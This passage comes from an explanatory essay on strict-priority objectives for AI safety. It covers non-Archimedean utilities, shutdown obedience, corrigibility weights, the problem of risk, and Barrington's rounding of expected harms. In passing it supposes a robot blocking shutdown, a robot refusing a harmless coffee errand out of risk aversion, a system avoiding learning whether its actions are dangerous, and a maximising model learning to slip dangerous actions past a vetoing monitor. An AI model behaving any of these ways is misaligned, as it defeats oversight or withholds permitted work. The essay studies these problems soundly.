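All three would give NaN with ordinary computer infinities. Division also works, so (−10ω² + 16 + 42η²)/(5ω² + 7), for example, is exactly −2 + 6η².

The program stores each number as a list of coefficients, one for each power of ω, so 2ω + 5 becomes (2, 5). It adds numbers coefficient by coefficient, multiplies them like polynomials, and compares them by the highest power whose coefficients differ. A large penalty can't absorb a small everyday loss because the list stores them separately. Some results, such as 1/(1 + η), have infinitely many terms, so the program keeps a fixed number of them.

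Fiaschi and Cococcioni prove that minimising the losses f₁, f₂ and f₃ in strict order is equivalent to minimising the single loss

f₁ + ηf₂ + η²f₃

Plain gradient descent still doesn't work with infinitesimal weights. For the loss x²/2 + ηy²/2, the gradient with respect to y is ηy, so any finite number of ordinary steps moves y by only an infinitesimal amount. This is the condition-number problem with an infinite condition number. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which is η here, so it takes y to zero in one step.

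Their algorithm uses Newton steps of this kind for quadratic programming, which minimises a quadratic function subject to linear constraints. It is an interior-point method, so like the logarithmic barriers it approaches the answer from inside the permitted region. Infinite numbers also help when it isn't known whether the constraints can all hold. The usual method adds artificial variables with a "sufficiently big" penalty, which is hard to choose in advance, but a penalty of ω is always big enough if the problem's coefficients are all ordinary numbers. The paper demonstrates the algorithm on four test problems.

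Fiaschi and Cococcioni (2024) also apply the approach to deep learning in *Informed Deep Hierarchical Classification*, which considers images with labels at several levels, such as "animal" and then "cat". They treat the broad label as infinitely more important than the specific one, and use this ordering to design a network with a projection before each output layer. On three image datasets, it performed comparably to or better than an established network that gradually moves its loss weights from the broad labels to the specific ones. It also had far fewer parameters, took less time to train and had no loss weights to tune. However, every image in these datasets has a label at each level, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the top-priority loss is almost always zero, as it would be if it penalized only rare catastrophes.

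A programmer could also enforce a strict order with ordinary numbers, by storing the catastrophe loss and the everyday loss separately and comparing them in order. A list of coefficients is itself a list of ordinary numbers, so its main benefit is convenience: an existing algorithm can handle a strict order in one run with few changes. For quadratic programming, this avoids the more complicated constraints that arise from solving for one objective at a time. However, the arithmetic is slower, since multiplying two five-term numbers takes up to 25 ordinary multiplications.

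### Which preferences require a strict order

The case for lexicographic objectives in AI safety is partly mathematical. In standard decision theory, preferences that satisfy four axioms can be represented by a single number whose average the decision-maker maximises. One axiom, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying the other three axioms, but not necessarily continuity, can be represented by lists of numbers compared lexicographically.

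Shakerinava and colleagues apply this to catastrophes. They replace continuity with an axiom they call Safety First, which says that any gamble with a positive chance of catastrophe is worse than every gamble with none. Continuity still holds among safe outcomes. They prove that two numbers are then enough to rank gambles: the probability of avoiding the catastrophe and the everyday value.

The Safety First axiom only compares risky options with perfectly safe ones. To rank two risky options, the proof also uses the independence axiom, which lets us ignore whatever the options have in common. Suppose one route has a crash probability of 0.001 and another has 0.002. They share a 0.001 chance of a crash. Removing it leaves a choice between a safe flight and a slightly risky one, and under Safety First the safe flight is preferred. The route with the lower crash probability therefore ranks higher,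 whereas an infinite penalty left the two tied at −∞.

For decisions over time, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that one policy without random choices is best from every starting state. Constrained problems don't always have such a policy, and their best policy may have to randomise. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the Safety First model, because it assumes that the program discounts every score in the list, and that model doesn't discount the probability of catastrophe. They offer no new training algorithm, and they acknowledge that objectives which can't be traded off at all may be uncommon in practice.

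### Obeying a shutdown instruction

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make a similar argument about shutting down an AI system. They want a robot that never blocks a shutdown when told to stop and never causes one otherwise. Its preferences between tasks should also be independent of its preferences about shutdown. They prove that these conditions require a bonus for obeying, and that what earns the bonus must depend on the instruction.

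A finite bonus for obedience has to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying, so it has to grow with the number of tasks. If each task is worth up to 1, a bonus of 10 is enough for nine tasks but not for 20. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but it would give every obedient action infinite value, and the robot couldn't choose between tasks. A lexicographic utility avoids both problems by ranking actions by obedience first and using task value only to break ties.

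This is a good reason to prefer a strict order when the number of tasks has no known upper limit. With a known limit, a finite bonus gives the same preferences, so "requires" in the title is too strong. The proof also assumes that the robot directly chooses whether to obey. If its actions only changed the probability that a shutdown succeeds, even tiny differences in that probability would take priority over the task.

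### Five utilities with finite gaps

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses large gaps between finite weights instead. A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi adds five utilities with decreasing weights w₁ to w₅:

1. waiting for human approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch working
3. making only true statements
4. avoiding irreversible effects
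5. the everyday task, whose value lies between −B and B

Waiting for approval scores +1, while acting without it scores −1, so waiting gains 2w₁. At worst it could lose 2w₃ on truthfulness, w₄ on irreversible effects and 2Bw₅ on the task. Dividing by two gives the condition

w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + Bw₅

The lower priorities similarly require w₃ > w₄/2 + Bw₅ and w₄ > 2Bw₅/c. The argument works only if c is the smallest penalty that any irreversible effect can receive.

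The weights can be moderate. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, the values 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy every condition. The largest weight is 34 times the smallest, rather than 10^12 times, because the utilities are bounded and the relevant differences can't be arbitrarily small. If c were one in a million, w₄ would have to exceed two million.

Nayebi proves that under these conditions the best policy in a one-round game always waits for approval, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. The result also tolerates some error. If the learned total utility is wrong by at most e₁ in every situation, and the policy falls short of the best by at most e₂, then

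probability of failure ≤ C(e₂ + 4e₁)

where C depends on how comfortably the weights meet the conditions. For the weights above, C is about 11, so guaranteeing a failure probability below one in a million requires a combined error below about 0.00000009. Larger weights may not help, because they also multiply any error in the safety scores.

The error condition is also demanding because the theorem needs a limit on the error in every possible situation, while the paper's abstract describes utilities learned to a given mean-squared error. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong about a rare catastrophe.

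The multi-round guarantee applies only when future rewards are heavily discounted. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in a round. One of these margins can't be larger than w₄, which is less than a quarter of that reward because it is the smallest of the four safety weights. The condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, so that a reward one round away counts for less than a ninth of its value. Typical values of γ are 0.99 or higher. The failure bound also grows rapidly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.05, ten rounds multiply it by about 540 billion.

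### The problem of risk

Strict priority is simple when actions have certain results, but when results are uncertain, even a tiny difference in the probability of catastrophe outranks everything else. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not kill anyone and is asked to drive out for coffee. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot would refuse. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of risk, for instance in Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010).

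In the one-parameter model, a strict order sends x to −1 whenever the shortcut has any chance of causing a catastrophe, however much time the shortcut saves. More generally, the everyday objective counts only when two options have exactly the same risk, which almost never happens with real probabilities.

In practice, a program compares estimates of safety, so random error can determine which option it chooses. Suppose two routes both have a crash probability of one in 100,000, and the program simulates each a million times. Each route will have about 10 simulated crashes, but the two counts will be equal only about 9% of the time. The other 91% of the time, the program will choose the route with fewer simulated crashes, even if the other delivers ten times as many parcels.

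With too little data, a strict order can make the program ignore the danger instead of the everyday task. If the program simulates each route only 1,000 times, there is a 98% chance that it sees no crashes on either route. Both estimated risks are then zero, so the program chooses by the everyday objective alone. Even if one route were ten times as dangerous as the other, the chance of seeing no crashes would be about 90%.

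### Rounding small risks to zero

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes giving AI systems absolute prohibitions while still letting them take small risks of violating them. For each action, the system multiplies the severity of each possible violation by its probability and adds up the results. It then rounds the total to the nearest multiple of some number n. The system chooses the action with the smallest rounded total and breaks ties by everyday value, which is not rounded.

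Suppose the violations are deaths and n is 0.05. A 1% risk of killing one person gives an expected 0.01 deaths, which rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify it. A 50% risk gives 0.5, which no benefit can justify if a safe alternative exists. The everyday value also includes the harm of a death, so the system still prefers the less dangerous of two options that round to the same number.

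Unlike ignoring small probabilities, rounding the expected violation still counts unlikely harms if they are large enough. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing one person rounds to zero expected deaths, but the same chance of killing a billion people is one expected death, which rounding leaves unchanged. Rounding also helps when every option is dangerous. If two options have almost the same high risk, their expected violations will usually round to the same number, and the system can choose the option that does more good.

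Rounding small expected violations to zero makes the rule somewhat inconsistent. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and exactly one chamber is loaded. If it is chamber 1, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling leads to many other deaths. If it is any other chamber, pulling only frightens her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. The expected violation is 0.01 deaths, which rounds to zero, so he should pull if enough lives are at stake. Yet if he knew which chamber was loaded, he should not pull, whichever it was. Pulling would be a certain killing if it was chamber 1, and would frighten Amber for nothing if it was another.

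This violates the sure-thing principle, under which you should choose an action without knowing whether something is true if you would choose it either way. The principle is closely related to the independence axiom that Shakerinava and colleagues keep. Barrington accepts the violation, arguing that someone with absolute duties doesn't judge actions by their outcomes alone. But if Ronnie checked the gun first, he would never pull, so the everyday value favours not checking. An AI system trained this way could similarly have a reason to avoid finding out whether its actions are dangerous.

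Rounding also creates thresholds. With n = 0.05, an expected 0.024 deaths rounds to zero and 0.026 rounds to 0.05, so a tiny increase in risk can outweigh any benefit. Barrington considers this desirable, because a system that always let benefits justify a little more risk would be maximising expected value. With rounding, noise in the estimates matters only near a threshold.

Small risks can still add up. If Ronnie takes 100 actions that each have a 1% chance of killing someone, each risk rounds to zero, but the chance of at least one death is about 63%. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the system uses up its allowance of risk. This resembles the safety budgets described earlier and requires the system to track the risks it has already taken.

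### How rounding compares with a tolerance

The tolerance in the algorithm of Skalse and colleagues serves nearly the same purpose. They even suggest implementing it by converting the predicted returns to a low-precision number format and letting the rounding error act as the tolerance. Rounding compares each option with a fixed grid, though, while their main algorithm compares it with the best option available. The difference can change the choice:

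| Option | Risk | Everyday value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.008 | 2 |
| C | 0.016 | 3 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the program keeps A and B and chooses B. If A becomes unavailable, it keeps B and C and chooses C, even though it hadn't chosen A. Rounding the risks to the nearest 0.01 instead gives 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so the program chooses A, or B if A is unavailable. With rounding, removing an option that the program wouldn't have chosen never changes its choice.

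Both methods require the designer to choose a number, which the strict order was supposed to make unnecessary. A designer who can accept a crash probability of at most one in a billion has to set n to about two in a billion. The program then has to estimate risks that precisely, which takes billions of simulated flights or a reliable way to sample crashes more often. The policy-based algorithm lets its tolerance shrink to zero during training, which brings back both the strict order and the problem of risk.

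### Training a system to refuse risks

Barrington proposes two ways to train such a system but tests neither. The first rewards the system according to the risks it takes as well as the results. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary training rewards the system when the patient recovers and punishes it heavily when the patient dies. Barrington would punish it every time it prescribes the drug, even when the patient recovers.

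Penalising each action according to its risk of catastrophe would solve much of the problem of sampling rare catastrophes. If a manoeuvre has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, the program gets a moderate penalty on every attempt instead of a huge one about once in a million attempts. The gradient stays at an ordinary size, so clipping and adaptive optimisers distort it little. But the program that assigns the rewards must already have an estimate of the risk, which is hard to obtain for rare catastrophes.

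The other proposal uses two models. One maximises ordinary reward but can act only through the second, which vetoes any action with an unacceptable risk. The veto works like the yes-or-no masks described earlier, except that a trained model judges the risk, so it can reject an action before that action has caused any damage. The maximising model learns not to propose actions that the vetoing model will reject. It can also learn to propose dangerous actions that the vetoing model wrongly accepts, so the vetoing model has to be most accurate on the actions that the maximising model is trained to find.
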